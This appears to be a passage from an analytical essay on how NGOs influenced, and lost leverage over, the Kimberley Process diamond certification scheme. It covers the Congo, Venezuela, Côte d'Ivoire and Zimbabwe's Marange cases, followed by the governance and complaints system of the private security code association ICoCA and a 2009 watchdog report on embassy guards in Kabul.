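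But the embargo achieved little by itself. The panel found that UNITA could still sell its diamonds, and that the industry had not exposed or punished dealers it knew were buying them. De Beers's withdrawal from Angola seems to have had more effect. The panel heard substantial anecdotal evidence that the withdrawal had made UNITA's diamonds harder to sell and lowered their price. De Beers withdrew five months before the panel reported, while both Fowler and the NGOs were pressing it, so the timing doesn't show whether it acted out of fear of its customers' reaction or of the United Nations.

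Governments of producing countries turned the pressure into negotiations. South Africa, Botswana and Namibia called the first meeting, at Kimberley in South Africa in May 2000, because they worried that images of African wars would reduce demand for all African diamonds. They were responding to the same threat from consumers that had alarmed De Beers, but they chose to seek a certification scheme and had the diplomatic standing to bring Britain, Belgium and the United States into the talks.

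According to a review in *Domestic Actors, 9/11 and Diamonds*, most research on the scheme's origins, including work by Virginia Haufler and by Andrew Grant and Ian Taylor, emphasises the NGOs' dominant role in putting the issue on the agenda and influencing the industry. That is a narrower claim than that NGOs created the scheme. They supplied the evidence and the threat to sales, but governments decided the rules.

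### The founding bargain

The NGOs' place in the talks was insecure at first. Wright recalls in a chapter on the scheme that some governments, particularly the more authoritarian ones, saw civil-society groups as intrusive and lacking a popular mandate. Alex Yearsley of Global Witness told Bieri that some states tried to keep his organisation out of one meeting, and that others threatened to boycott the meeting if it was excluded. According to Bieri, the NGOs' presence at first served mainly to make the talks look legitimate, but many delegations came to value their expertise.

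Negotiators meant to finish by October 2001. In April that year, NGOs at a meeting in Brussels complained publicly about delays, and De Beers shared their frustration with governments. Thirty-seven states and the European Commission did not adopt the scheme until November 2002, at Interlaken in Switzerland, and it came into force on 1 January 2003.

The *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* defines "conflict diamonds" as rough diamonds that rebels or their allies use to fund a war against a legitimate government, as described in United Nations resolutions. This excludes all polished diamonds, as well as rough diamonds sold by a government's own soldiers. The definition suited the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone, where rebels were selling diamonds to fight recognised governments. It also suited the governments that had to agree to it, because it placed no limits on their own armies. The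 omission of government forces became critical in 2008, when Zimbabwean forces killed miners at Marange.

Participants in the Kimberley Process decide by consensus, which the *Rules of Procedure of Meetings of the Plenary* (2003) define as no participant present making a formal objection. One government can therefore block a decision that all the others support. In Parker (2025), *Kimberley Process fails to reach consensus on redefinition of conflict diamonds*, the World Diamond Council complained that a small number of participants had blocked a revised definition of conflict diamonds in November 2025, after three years of preparation.

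Under the 2003 rules, observers from industry and civil society receive the documents, speak at meetings and propose agenda items, decisions and amendments, but they can't block a decision by formally objecting. The plenary, the annual meeting of all participants, can revoke an observer's invitation to a working group only by consensus, so one friendly government can protect an NGO that others want to remove. In return, observers are expected to make "every effort" to keep discussions of a country's compliance strictly confidential, which is awkward for watchdogs because their leverage depends on publishing.

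Partnership Africa Canada had proposed a permanent, independent commission under the United Nations to set standards for governments and companies and monitor them. Under the Kimberley scheme, governments would instead monitor one another, and a review mission could visit a country only with its consent. Global Witness, Amnesty International and other NGOs objected before the launch that the scheme still lacked regular, independent monitoring of national controls, the German broadcaster DW reported in *Diamond Scheme Nears Completion Amid Skepticism*. Global Witness and Partnership Africa Canada joined the scheme anyway and, from inside it, kept pressing for monitoring.

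### How the NGOs monitored

The NGOs got part of what they wanted in October 2003, when the plenary adopted a peer review system. Each participant would report annually on its controls and could invite a team to inspect them. A typical team had three government officials, one industry representative and one person from an NGO. If there were credible signs of serious non-compliance, the KP could propose a review mission. The United Arab Emirates was the first to invite a team. Others followed, and it eventually became embarrassing not to invite one. Between 2004 and 2007 every participant except Venezuela received a visit.

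NGOs also sat in the working groups on monitoring, statistics, artisanal mining and other subjects, though not in the one that chose the next chair. Bieri thinks this gave them considerable influence, because the working groups prepared most of the decisions. NGOs could help draft a recommendation before any government could formally object to it. This was expensive, however. The KP had no central budget or secretariat, and both Global Witness and Partnership Africa Canada had to employ full-time staff to keep up with the work.

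Trade statistics gave the NGOs a way to decide where to look. Participants undertake to publish import and export figures every quarter and production figures twice a year, by weight and by value. Anyone analysing them can make two comparisons:

- **Within one country:** over time, exports cannot exceed production plus imports, apart from stones taken out of existing stocks. A large excess suggests that diamonds are entering unrecorded.
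- **Between two countries:** the exports that one country records to another should roughly match the imports that the other records from it. Partnership Africa Canada had used a version of this test on Belgium's figures.

Both tests can miss smuggling. Suppose a country mines 1 million carats, smugglers bring in another 100,000, and officials record production of 1.1 million. Exports then match recorded production, and neither test shows a problem. To find the extra stones, somebody has to visit the mines and estimate how much they can produce.

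NGOs therefore continued to do their own fieldwork. In 2006 Partnership Africa Canada reported that diamonds were being smuggled out of Venezuela on a massive scale. A KP team finally went there in October 2008 and found much the same thing. Independent research also helped the NGOs work around the confidentiality rule, because they could publish what they had found themselves.

Official visits varied in quality. In 2008 a nine-member team went to Guinea, where diamond exports had risen by 600 per cent in two years, but spent less than two hours outside the capital. Its report was still unfinished almost eleven months later. Ian Smillie had co-written Partnership Africa Canada's report on Sierra Leone and helped to design the peer reviews. He told a diamond conference in 2009 that the system was "a disaster", though he accepted that some reviews were thorough.

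### The removal of the Republic of Congo

The KP's clearest early success concerned the Republic of Congo, the smaller neighbour of the Democratic Republic of Congo. The KP had admitted the country in 2003 because it had passed the necessary regulations, but nobody had checked whether it enforced them.

According to Africa Confidential's *Caught out*, the country produced about 50,000 carats of diamonds a year and exported between four and five million. An Associated Press story archived by Global Policy Forum put the trade at 5.2 million carats a year, roughly 100 times the production estimate. Even if output had been ten times higher than estimated, the country's mines could have supplied only about a tenth of the exports. The country reported no imports that would explain the difference.

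Canada held the chair in 2004 and decided to send a review mission, and the Congolese government agreed. The South African official Abbey Chikane led it from 31 May to 4 June. According to Canadian Mining Journal's *Republic of Congo Dropped from ‘Clean’ Diamond List*, the team included experts from Canada, Israel, the World Diamond Council and Partnership Africa Canada, and it saw no evidence of diamond production in the country. It concluded that smugglers had brought in virtually all the exported diamonds from neighbouring countries. Congolese officials had sent the diamonds through Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates to avoid stricter checks in Antwerp.

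On 9 July the chair, Tim Martin, announced that the Republic of Congo was no longer a participant. The founding text contains no procedure for expulsion, but it says the scheme is open to countries "willing and able" to meet its requirements, and the mission had shown that the Republic of Congo did not meet them. Martin did not wait for the October plenary, where a single objection might have stopped him. IDEX Online reported that the diamond industry supported him. The British government did too.

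The NGOs did not make this decision, but they pressed for a review system and contributed an expert to the team, who made it harder for governments to hide the findings. Other people also knew about the smuggling. In *Kimberley Process Gets Some Teeth* (2004), Global Witness wrote that the mission had confirmed evidence that was already well documented. The chair then acted as the third-party enforcer, though the Christian Science Monitor's *Diamond trade cleans up* warned at the time that future chairs might be less aggressive.

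Removal mattered because participants may trade rough diamonds only with one another. *RoC Bows to Kimberly Ruling, Halts Diamond Exports* (Golan, 2004) reported that in August the Congolese mines minister told parliament the country had suspended all diamond exports. But two countries outside the scheme could still legally trade with each other. In July 2005 Global Witness (2005) used Lebanese customs data to show that Lebanon, then also outside the scheme, had imported Congolese diamonds worth $156 million. The finding gave participants a reason to question Lebanon's pending application to join.

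The KP readmitted the Republic of Congo in 2007, after the government convinced experts that it had tightened its controls. When Bieri published her history in 2009, the KP had still not expelled any other country.

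## Why did the NGOs' leverage over the diamond scheme run out?

One determined chair was enough to remove the Republic of Congo from the Kimberley Process (KP). NGOs also brought the KP evidence of smuggling from Côte d'Ivoire and Venezuela, and of smuggling and mass killing at Marange in Zimbabwe, but governments did far less about these cases. By the end of 2017, Global Witness and Partnership Africa Canada, the two NGOs that had campaigned hardest for the scheme, had left it.

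### Côte d'Ivoire and Venezuela

Governments had designed the Kimberley Process to handle cases like Côte d'Ivoire. Rebels held the north, where the country's diamond fields lie, and in December 2005 the United Nations Security Council banned imports of Ivorian rough diamonds. But smugglers can carry stones across a land border without a certificate, and dealers on the other side can pass them off as local.

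The KP's experts tried to make it harder to pass off Ivorian diamonds as Ghanaian. The Kimberley Process reported that they drew up "footprints" of each country's production, which are diagrams showing how common stones of each size are. An official who saw a "Ghanaian" parcel with an Ivorian mix of sizes would then have reason to stop it. Governments also agreed in 2009 to monitor conflict diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire, according to *Kimberley Process meets to combat conflict-diamond trade* (Harvard International Law Journal, 2009). Two years later, *The Kimberley Process Derails over Zimbabwe* (2011), in Partnership Africa Canada's newsletter Other Facets, still described diamonds as "haemorrhaging" from the country. The NGOs blamed the KP's governments in general for this. The embargo depended on careful work by customs officers in several countries, and the KP could not make them do it.

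Venezuela's problem was smuggling, not rebels, and Partnership Africa Canada had exposed its scale in 2006. Ian Smillie, who had helped to design the KP's peer reviews, wrote in an essay published alongside AFP's *Campaign Group pulls out of 'failing' Blood Diamonds scheme* (2011) that all of Venezuela's diamonds were leaving illegally. After much argument, he wrote, the KP accepted a false assurance that mining would stop. Venezuela suspended itself from the diamond trade in 2008. In June 2011 a KP committee discussed the country's non-compliance yet again and referred it back to the working group on monitoring.

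Venezuela then made new commitments in 2012 and did not meet them. The next plenary attributed this to unforeseen circumstances and welcomed Venezuela's participation, according to the Kimberley Process' *Comunicado Final de la Reunión Plenaria del Proceso de Kimberley* (2013). No government had to veto a punishment, because the committees never proposed one that lasted. The industry's World Diamond Council pointed out in 2011 that both Venezuela and Côte d'Ivoire were under suspension. But suspension stops only lawful exports, and the complaint in both countries was about unlawful ones.

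### The killings at Marange

Zimbabwe's police moved into the Marange diamond fields, near the border with Mozambique, in November 2006 to stop smuggling. Witnesses told Human Rights Watch (2009), an international NGO, that the police killed, tortured and beat people there. On 27 October 2008 the army took over in an operation called Hakudzokwi, or "No Return". Soldiers fired indiscriminately at miners and villagers over three weeks. Between 1 and 12 November the hospital in the nearby city of Mutare received 107 bodies from Marange, many with visible bullet wounds, and eventually had to turn trucks away. These details come from Human Rights Watch's research, which the Zimbabwean archive NTJWG has preserved.

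The NGOs in the KP reacted within weeks. On 12 December their Civil Society Coalition called for Zimbabwe's suspension in a statement published by Partnership Africa Canada, now called IMPACT (2008). They had reports of up to 50 deaths at the time. In February 2009 Human Rights Watch interviewed more than 100 people, including soldiers, police officers, miners and medical staff, and its report *Deliberate Chaos* put the number killed at about 200.

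A ten-member KP team visited Zimbabwe from 30 June to 4 July 2009 and largely confirmed what the NGOs had found. *Final KP Review Mission Report Calls Zimbabwe to Suspend Self from KP* (Golan, 2009) summarises its conclusions. The team heard first-hand accounts of killings and rapes, and saw soldiers using civilians to mine illegally. It also found a gap of 470,084 carats in the 2008 trade figures, equal to 59 per cent of Zimbabwe's production. Because government bodies were involved, the team judged the smuggling to be "on the account of" the state. It recommended that Zimbabwe suspend itself and said that, if it did not, the KP should consider suspending it for at least six months.

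The finding about smuggling mattered because it didn't depend on the definition of a conflict diamond. Every KP participant promises to control its own exports, so a government that smuggles diamonds breaks the rules whether or not rebels are involved.

Governments considered the recommendation in Swakopmund, Namibia, in November 2009. Human Rights Watch reported that Israel and Canada pushed for suspension, while South Africa, Namibia, Tanzania, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Russia supported Zimbabwe. The Russian delegation said there were no conflict diamonds in Zimbabwe. Since the KP decides by consensus, any one of Zimbabwe's supporters could have blocked suspension.

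Governments instead agreed on a work plan, set out in the Kimberley Process' *Administrative Decision* (2009). A KP monitor had to examine and certify each shipment of diamonds before it could leave Marange. Zimbabwe would license small-scale miners, tighten its border controls and commission an audit of its stockpiles. The army would withdraw in phases, "as investors take occupation", with no final date.

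The industry had its own reason for preferring a plan to a suspension. Cecilia Gardner of the World Diamond Council, who had been on the review team, told the trade magazine JCK that Venezuela had "just walked away" and that it was more important to keep Zimbabwe engaged (*The Kimberley Process and Zimbabwe, Once Again*). The NGOs had no veto, but they could have denounced the plan and asked friendly governments to object. They let it pass because they thought it "better than the status quo", Annie Dunnebacke of Global Witness told the magazine.

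### Two years of restrictions

The consensus rule had saved Zimbabwe from suspension, but lifting the restrictions also required every participant's agreement. For a time this gave the NGOs and their allies leverage, because Zimbabwe wanted to sell its diamonds and had to offer something in return.

Much depended on the monitor, Abbey Chikane, who had led the 2004 mission to the Republic of Congo. In a statement carried by Common Dreams (2010), Human Rights Watch complained that his first report concentrated on technical matters and played down the abuses. Its own researchers found in 2010 that killings had become less frequent but the army still controlled most of the diamond fields.

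At a meeting in Tel Aviv in June 2010, some governments tried to let diamond exports from Marange resume. Zimbabwe had recently arrested Farai Maguwu, a local researcher who had documented abuses there. The talks ran through the night without agreement, so the restrictions stayed. Global Witness reported that the NGOs called this the "least bad" outcome.

A month later, in St Petersburg, the KP authorised two shipments. In return, Zimbabwe agreed to let a group of local NGOs, known as the Local Focal Point, monitor the fields and report to the KP. According to Partnership Africa Canada, Zimbabwe exported its diamonds and then rejected calls to keep its side of the deal. A second review team visited in August and found some improvements, but concluded that Marange as a whole was far from compliant. According to Global Witness, when governments again failed to agree in Jerusalem that November,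 the NGOs acknowledged that mining companies had installed technical controls, but only in compounds that covered 3 per cent of the diamond fields.

The restrictions began to weaken in 2011, when Mathieu Yamba of the Democratic Republic of Congo became chair. In March he approved exports from Marange on his own authority. He did so again on 23 June, at a meeting in Kinshasa, for two companies, Marange Resources and Mbada. The United States, Canada and the European Union objected, although JCK reported that most participants had endorsed the proposal. Yamba had excused a country that broke the rules by using the same freedom to act without a vote that a chair had used in 2004 to remove one.

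Importing countries could ignore Yamba's notice, so it did not settle the matter. Partnership Africa Canada said that India, Israel, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates also declined to accept it, so most of the main trading and cutting centres were still refusing the diamonds. South Africa accepted the notice. Golan (2011) reported in *No Consensus, No Clarity on Zimbabwe Exports* that the president of the World Diamond Council said a deal had been close but time had run out.

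The deal was reached on 1 November 2011, again in Kinshasa. In a statement reposted by Core Sector Communique (2011), the World Diamond Council thanked the European Union for proposing it. Marange Resources and Mbada could export immediately, and other companies could follow once monitors had checked them. Yamba's notice in June had named the same two companies and set much the same condition for the rest. A third company, Anjin, received clearance on 17 November, according to the Kimberley Process' *Zimbabwe Annual Report 2011*.

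The Foreign Office minister Bellingham (2011) defended the agreement on behalf of the British government. He argued that without a deal even the worst mines might export, and that legal sales would help Zimbabwe's finance ministry collect the taxes it was owed. His first argument was a serious one, because Zimbabwe had threatened to export regardless. The agreement also kept independent monitors and gave civil society a role. Claude Kabemba, in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Politics, Principles and Practice* (2011), had likewise argued that keeping the trade inside the KP would preserve at least some transparency.

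In a statement published by Global Witness, the NGOs replied that the KP had given up its main leverage over Zimbabwe, because exports no longer depended on the country keeping its promises about soldiers, smuggling and small-scale miners. Local NGOs could still visit the fields but had lost the official status that was supposed to protect them from arrest. The KP also had not explained what would happen to stockpiled diamonds from the worst months of the violence, which the NGOs valued at hundreds of millions of dollars.

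### Leaving or staying

Smillie had left the KP in mid-2009, before the meeting in Swakopmund, because, as he later wrote, he "could no longer tolerate the hypocrisy and inaction". The NGOs lost one of their most experienced people but kept their seats.

The whole coalition walked out of the Kinshasa meeting in June 2011. In a statement, it declared a vote of no confidence and accused the KP of "presenting itself to the world as something it is not" (Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition, 2011). A note to a later Global Witness press release wrongly dates the walkout to June 2010. Gooch (2011), in *Global Witness Founding Director's statement on NGO Coalition walk-out from Kimberley Process*, wrote on 27 June 2011 that it had happened the week before, and in June 2010 the coalition had welcomed the result of the Tel Aviv meeting.

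The coalition then boycotted the November plenary. Yamba answered that the meeting would go ahead and that he would work with anyone willing. Governments approved the Marange exports without the NGOs present. It is hard to say whether attending would have mattered, since the NGOs could not have vetoed the deal. But they gave up the chance to lobby delegates over the wording that removed local monitors' status.

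Global Witness left the KP for good on 5 December 2011. Its statement listed three failures, in Côte d'Ivoire, Venezuela and Zimbabwe. Dunnebacke told JCK that the group had reached "the point of diminishing returns". It wanted to focus on standards under which companies investigate their own supply chains, hire independent auditors and publish the results, and wanted governments to write those standards into law. This would have made diamond companies answerable for their own conduct, whereas the KP mostly checks governments.

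Partnership Africa Canada agreed with every reason Global Witness gave for leaving the KP but stayed in it. Its research director, Alan Martin, called the KP necessary and wanted to see what it would do in 2012 under a United States chair. But he thought the NGOs had been wrong to treat it as the only body that could judge these cases, and he warned that other groups might leave if another year passed without reform.

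The World Diamond Council asked Global Witness to reconsider. Its president, Eli Izhakoff, argued that "you cannot contribute to the process if you are no longer engaged". He was partly right, because an outsider can't join a review team or help draft a decision. But Human Rights Watch, which did not belong to the coalition, had produced some of the most important evidence on Marange. The council also said the KP had shown it could enforce its rules by holding up legal exports from Marange for two years. The claim about exports was broadly true, apart from the shipments agreed in St Petersburg, and the NGOs' evidence had helped bring about the delay.

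The coalition stayed in the KP after 2011 but boycotted it again in 2016, when the United Arab Emirates held the chair. The NGOs considered Dubai's checks on African diamonds too weak for the country to lead the scheme, though they later returned. IMPACT left in December 2017, arguing that KP certificates gave consumers false confidence about where their diamonds came from. It has continued to criticise the scheme. In November 2025 it called the KP a poor model for governing minerals and noted that other industries had moved towards making companies responsible for checking their suppliers, according to *Kimberley Process stalls again on conflict diamond reform*.

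### What leaving achieved

The week Global Witness left, the remaining coalition members published a list of reforms and announced that, until governments adopted the reforms, they would tell the public that KP certificates were meaningless. Smillie's essay sets out the list. The table compares five of the demands with the situation in December 2026.

| Demand in December 2011 | Position in December 2026 |
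|---|---|
| Make respect for human rights part of the KP's standards | A 2021 declaration recognises wider problems, but the definition of conflict diamonds is the same |
| Add independent monitoring | Participants still review one another |
| Stop requiring consensus | Consensus still required |
| Cover cutting and polishing | The scheme still covers only rough diamonds |
| Create a small professional secretariat | A secretariat exists, with a funding mechanism for 2027–2029 |

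The secretariat is the one clear success, but the NGOs' exits probably didn't cause it. The Retail Jeweler (2011) reported that the plenary had endorsed the need for professional administrative support in November 2011, a month before Global Witness left. Governments then took years to act, and as late as 2019 they refused to commit to a permanent secretariat, according to the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition's *Conflict diamond certification scheme unable and unwilling to reform* (2019).

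Monitoring may even have got worse. The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition complained in *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025) that some countries had gone 10 to 15 years without a review visit and that many visits had become "tick-box" exercises. However, IANS reported that the monitoring group completed six review reports in 2026.

There are some signs of change in the diamond trade, but none clearly resulted from the NGOs' exits. After the June 2011 walkout, several North American dealers told Partnership Africa Canada by phone that they had already chosen to try to buy only from countries untainted by violence. A handful of calls can't show how common this was. Some British jewellers' associations set up ethics committees, which Smillie thought inadequate.

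Western governments did later act outside the KP, when they imposed sanctions on Russian diamonds after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. African producers accused them of bypassing the scheme. The sanctions were close to what Global Witness had hoped for, because they gave importers legal duties that didn't depend on the KP's agreement. But they were a response to the invasion, which came a decade after Global Witness had left the scheme.

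The NGOs that stayed achieved only a little more. By 2025 they had spent over eight years pressing for the words "systematic or widespread violence" in the KP's definition of conflict diamonds. The phrase seemed close to acceptance, but then talks on the whole definition collapsed.

### Four attempts to widen the definition

A three-year review of the Kimberley Process (KP) ended in New Delhi in 2019 without a new definition of conflict diamonds. Another attempt failed in 2022, although the president of the industry's representative body had told delegates in Botswana that failure was "not an option". By then Russia, a major diamond producer, had invaded Ukraine, a fellow KP member. The existing definition does not cover diamonds that help pay for a government's own war.

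In Dubai in November 2025, the industry proposed widening the definition of conflict diamonds to cover violence by militias, mercenaries, criminal networks, private security companies and other non-state groups. Every African delegation supported the proposal. Australia, Canada, the European Union, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom rejected it because it left out government police and armies. African governments replied that including state forces would violate their sovereignty. Jaff Bamenjo, the coalition's coordinator, told IDEX Online for *Sunk* (2025) that Russia and its allies also opposed including them.

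The World Diamond Council blamed the six, and its president told JCK that agreement had been extremely close (*Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With "Everybody Frustrated"*, 2025). The NGOs disagreed with both claims. They had sided with the six, and they insisted that vetoes had come "from all sides", since other governments would have blocked a text that included state forces. Hans Merket, a researcher in the coalition, called the effort "a lost cause" from the start, because the EU would never accept a new definition while the KP certified Russian diamonds as conflict-free.

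This left the NGOs opposing a reform that the industry wanted. The reform would have protected some people the current definition leaves out, such as villagers attacked by mercenaries or private guards. But it would not have covered Marange, where the killers were soldiers and police officers. Bamenjo called it a "lowering of standards" to condemn violence by some groups but not by governments. A critic could reasonably argue that a partial improvement was worth having and that the NGOs could have asked for the rest later. But the KP had taken so long to get this far that the NGOs had reason to doubt a second chance would come soon.

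In 2026 India took the chair and put more emphasis on promoting natural diamonds, whose prices and sales had been falling. Participants at the May meeting in Mumbai stressed the need to tell consumers about the KP's benefits, according to India's gem and jewellery export council, GJEPC (2026). The coalition objected that the scheme was becoming a "branding tool" for natural diamonds (JewelleryNet, *KP pushes natural diamonds, draws civil society concerns*, 2026). Its concern is understandable, because the certificate already reassures buyers about more than the scheme checks, and officials whose job includes promoting diamonds have less reason to publicise abuses.

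The industry tried once more to settle the definition of conflict diamonds at the New Delhi plenary. On 30 November the World Diamond Council's new president, Ronnie VanderLinden, asked for an immediate decision rather than "three more years of back and forth", according to IDEX Online's *WDC Chief*. The meeting ended on 4 December with no agreement on the definition and no final communiqué. Governments adopted four decisions, all about the secretariat's finances or who would hold the chair. VanderLinden said he would ask Ghana, which chairs the KP in 2027, to take up the definition again.

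According to IDEX Online, the coalition said in its closing assessment that participants could not even agree on whether to acknowledge concerns about diamonds financing Russia's war. The coalition also raised authorities' use of excessive force against small-scale miners, and argued that the KP should deal with any case in which diamond revenue helps fund armed conflict.

### Definition, consumers or consensus

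The narrow definition of conflict diamonds explains little of what went wrong in the KP up to 2011, though many critics blame it. Côte d'Ivoire's rebels fell within the definition, and the diamonds still got out. Venezuela broke the rules on export controls, which apply whatever the definition says. Zimbabwe's supporters used the definition to defend the country, but the KP still restricted exports from Marange for two years. During the Kinshasa meeting in June 2011, JCK argued that the definition was not the most important issue. It matters more today, because it gives Russia a good answer to anyone who calls its stones conflict diamonds. Even so, the coalition itself says that a better definition would not repair the KP, since some government would veto any attempt to apply it. The NGOs have also become more cautious about bans. They say that an embargo on the Central African Republic,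 without other help for the country, encouraged smuggling and violence.

The loss of consumer pressure is a more promising explanation, though the evidence is thin. In 2000 South Africa and Namibia helped start the KP because they feared that images of war would put customers off all African diamonds. In 2009 both supported Zimbabwe, after reports of killings at least as shocking. They may have stopped worrying about customers, or loyalty to a neighbouring government may have outweighed the worry. Human Rights Watch called for a boycott of Marange diamonds that November, but shoppers had no way to recognise the stones, and nobody seems to have measured whether they tried to avoid them. Partnership Africa Canada insisted in 2011 that consumers would not buy diamonds linked to violence. It pointed out that North America and Europe made up 60 per cent of the market, but gave no sales figures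 showing that anyone had stopped buying.

Weak consumer pressure also doesn't explain the recent deadlock. The industry and the African producers both wanted a wider definition of conflict diamonds in 2025, partly to keep buyers' confidence, but couldn't get one. In 2000 the threat to sales had pushed companies, African producers and Western governments in the same direction, but in Dubai the producers and the Western governments disagreed over sovereignty and Russia.

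The consensus rule is the best-supported explanation. It prevented Zimbabwe's suspension in 2009, against the advice of the KP's own investigators, and has blocked every attempt to change the definition of conflict diamonds. Dunnebacke blamed the rule at the time, but she also blamed "a serious lack of political will", IDEX Online reported. That lack of will is needed to explain why the governments that had been blocking exports from Marange agreed to let them resume in November 2011, since any one of them could have kept the restrictions in place.

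Majority voting, which many NGOs have wanted, might not have helped them much. Most participants were ready to release the Marange diamonds in June 2011, so a vote would probably have ended the restrictions about four months earlier. In Dubai, 30 countries endorsed the definition the coalition opposed, and only six participants rejected it. The NGOs had benefited from the consensus rule whenever a few determined governments were on their side, and they lost their leverage over Zimbabwe when those governments decided to settle.

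## What can civil society enforce under the private security code?

NGOs elect a third of the board of the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) and help decide whether to suspend or expel a company, whereas they had no vote in the Kimberley Process (KP). But ICoCA expelled no members in the year to October 2025, and its annual report does not give the outcome of any complaint.

### Votes and vetoes

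ICoCA's constitution, *The Articles of Association*, divides members into three groups, or pillars: security companies, civil-society organisations and governments. To join, an NGO must be an independent non-profit with a record of work on human rights, the laws of war or the rule of law. ICoCA looks at the NGO's funding from companies and governments, and its working ties with them, before accepting that it is independent.

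Each pillar elects four of the twelve directors, and companies have no vote on who fills the NGOs' seats. A board decision normally needs eight votes, with at least two from each pillar. If all four NGO directors want to suspend a company, they need the votes of at least two government directors and two company directors. Even if all four government directors agree, the NGOs still need two company votes, so any three company directors can block a suspension. Three NGO directors can also block a decision, but that doesn't help NGOs that want the board to act.

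No single director can block a decision, whereas a single government can in the KP. But vacancies make blocking easier. When one of the government seats was empty in October 2025, two of the three remaining government directors could have done it.

All members vote in a General Assembly, where most decisions need a majority in each pillar and an amendment to the code needs two-thirds of the members present in each. If all 60 member NGOs attended, 21 of them could stop companies and governments from weakening the code. An AI company can weaken its safety framework by publishing a new version, but a security company that finds the code too strict has to persuade the NGOs or resign. The same rule makes the code hard to strengthen, because just over a third of the companies can block an amendment. MacLeod (2015), in *Private Security Companies and Shared Responsibility*, describes the arrangement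 as self-regulation "plus".

### From certificate to complaint

To become certified, a company must show that an auditor has approved it under a national or international standard the board recognises, supply any further information the board asks for, and publicly declare that it will follow the code. Certification lasts three years and covers the company's systems and policies.

ICoCA checks conduct separately. Companies send it a self-assessment every year, and its staff follow news reports in several languages and visit some sites. More than forty civil-society organisations help with this work, and ICoCA's *Monitoring* page calls them its "eyes and ears on the ground". Any member, including an NGO, can request a field review, but the board can refuse. When staff find a possible violation, they discuss it with the company and refer it to the board, which can set a deadline for correcting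 it. If the company misses the deadline without taking reasonable action, the board must begin suspension proceedings.

People harmed by a member company can also complain. Suppose that a guard beats a man who lives near a mine:

1. The man, or an NGO acting for him, files a complaint with ICoCA's staff. He has to describe specific conduct that would break the code and say how it harmed him. ICoCA does not consider purely contractual or personnel disputes.
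2. The staff tell him where he can seek a remedy, which may be the company's own grievance procedure. They can help him to reach it but must stay neutral, so they don't argue his case.
3. If he answers that the procedure is unfair, inaccessible or unable to give him an effective remedy, the staff review that claim. They can discuss any shortcomings with him and the company.
4. The board can then suggest another procedure, propose mediation or recommend that the company take corrective action by a set date. It can't order the company to compensate him.
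5. If the company takes reasonable action, or both sides agree to use another suitable procedure, the board can close the complaint. If the company refuses or does not cooperate in good faith, the board has to act, and may suspend or expel it.

ICoCA examines how the company handled the man's grievance and never has to decide whether the guard beat him. Any finding about the beating would have to come from ICoCA's monitoring. The reason for starting with the company is that the United Nations' principles on business and human rights make states and businesses share responsibility for remedies, as Wallace (2017) explains, and that a company can pay compensation or dismiss a guard faster than a court can act. But under this procedure, an injured man is expected to complain first to the employer of the person who injured him.

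ICoCA has described one review in some detail, though it did not begin with a complaint of this kind. In April 2024, several independent UN human rights experts alleged violations at North Mara, a gold mine in Tanzania run by the mining company Barrick. They mentioned the mine's security company, which ICoCA had certified. ICoCA visited the mine in December and consulted guards, managers, police, NGOs and local people. According to its *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025), ICoCA found no credible evidence that the security company had taken part in abuses. It gave the company and Barrick a detailed report with recommendations, and agreed to return.

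ICoCA examined only the private guards and how they fitted into the mine's security. It did not investigate the police or other public forces, so abuses may still have occurred at the mine even though ICoCA cleared the company. The published account doesn't name the company or set out the evidence, which makes it hard for an outside NGO to check the conclusion.

### Nine complaints and no expulsions

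The most recent full set of figures covers the year to 31 October 2025.

| ICoCA's record | Number |
|---|---|
| Companies | 177 |
| Civil-society organisations | 60 |
| Governments | 8 |
| Complaints against security companies | 9 |
| Complaints not accepted because they concerned other kinds of organisation | 9 |
| Active compliance concerns | 7 |
| Memberships terminated | 0 |
| Complaints resolved, suspensions, site visits | No figures in ICoCA's monitoring summary |

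Only 85 of the 177 companies held ICoCA certification. Another 22 were transitional members working towards certification, and 70 were affiliates, a lesser status. A client who sees ICoCA's name in a company's brochure should ask which kind of membership the company has.

Nine complaints is very few for companies that work in 106 countries and territories. The companies may behave well, or villagers may never have heard of ICoCA, may fear reprisals or may doubt that complaining will help. We can't tell which from the total alone. The absence of expulsions is just as ambiguous, since the board may have persuaded every company to correct its mistakes or may have let every company off.

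Publishing outcomes would settle some of this. It would also deter other companies, which have to guess how likely ICoCA is to act and how serious the consequences would be. A company that reads about a competitor's suspension can raise its estimate of both, but it learns nothing from a case that ICoCA settled privately. Buyers and investors don't learn about those cases either. A buyer might notice a missing name in ICoCA's registry of certified companies, but a company that received a serious warning and kept its certificate would look the same as one with a clean record.

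Confidentiality may make companies more willing to share incident reports, and some complainants need it as protection from reprisals. ICoCA could still publish anonymous summaries that give the type of allegation, the action the board asked for and whether the company took it. The board can issue a public statement about a review once it has consulted those involved. ICoCA has listed wider public reporting on monitoring and complaints among its priorities for 2025–26.

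### The embassy guards in Kabul

In September 2009, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a nonprofit in Washington, accused ArmorGroup North America of misconduct. POGO had no vote and no industry code to rely on. ArmorGroup supplied about 450 guards and supervisors to protect the United States embassy in Kabul, and nearly a tenth of its American and other expatriate guards had contacted POGO individually. POGO interviewed witnesses and gathered memos, emails, photographs and videos, then set out its findings in its *Letter to Secretary of State Hillary Clinton regarding U.S. Embassy in Kabul* (2009).

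ArmorGroup's contract limited guards to 12 consecutive hours on duty. In an April 2009 memo that POGO obtained, the guard force's commander reported that guards worked 14-hour days for up to eight weeks in a row and were chronically short of sleep. Nearly two-thirds of the force were Nepalese Gurkhas, most of whom could not speak adequate English, so guards sometimes mimed instructions to one another. Supervisors had also taken weapons and night-vision goggles from the embassy for a reconnaissance trip around Kabul, a mission the guards had never trained for.

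The allegations that drew most attention concerned the guards' camp. POGO wrote that about 30 supervisors and guards took part in drunken, sexually humiliating hazing, and that those who refused risked ridicule, demotion or dismissal. It had photographs, and an Afghan kitchen worker had signed a statement that a supervisor grabbed his face and made an obscene remark to him, and that he was too frightened to answer.

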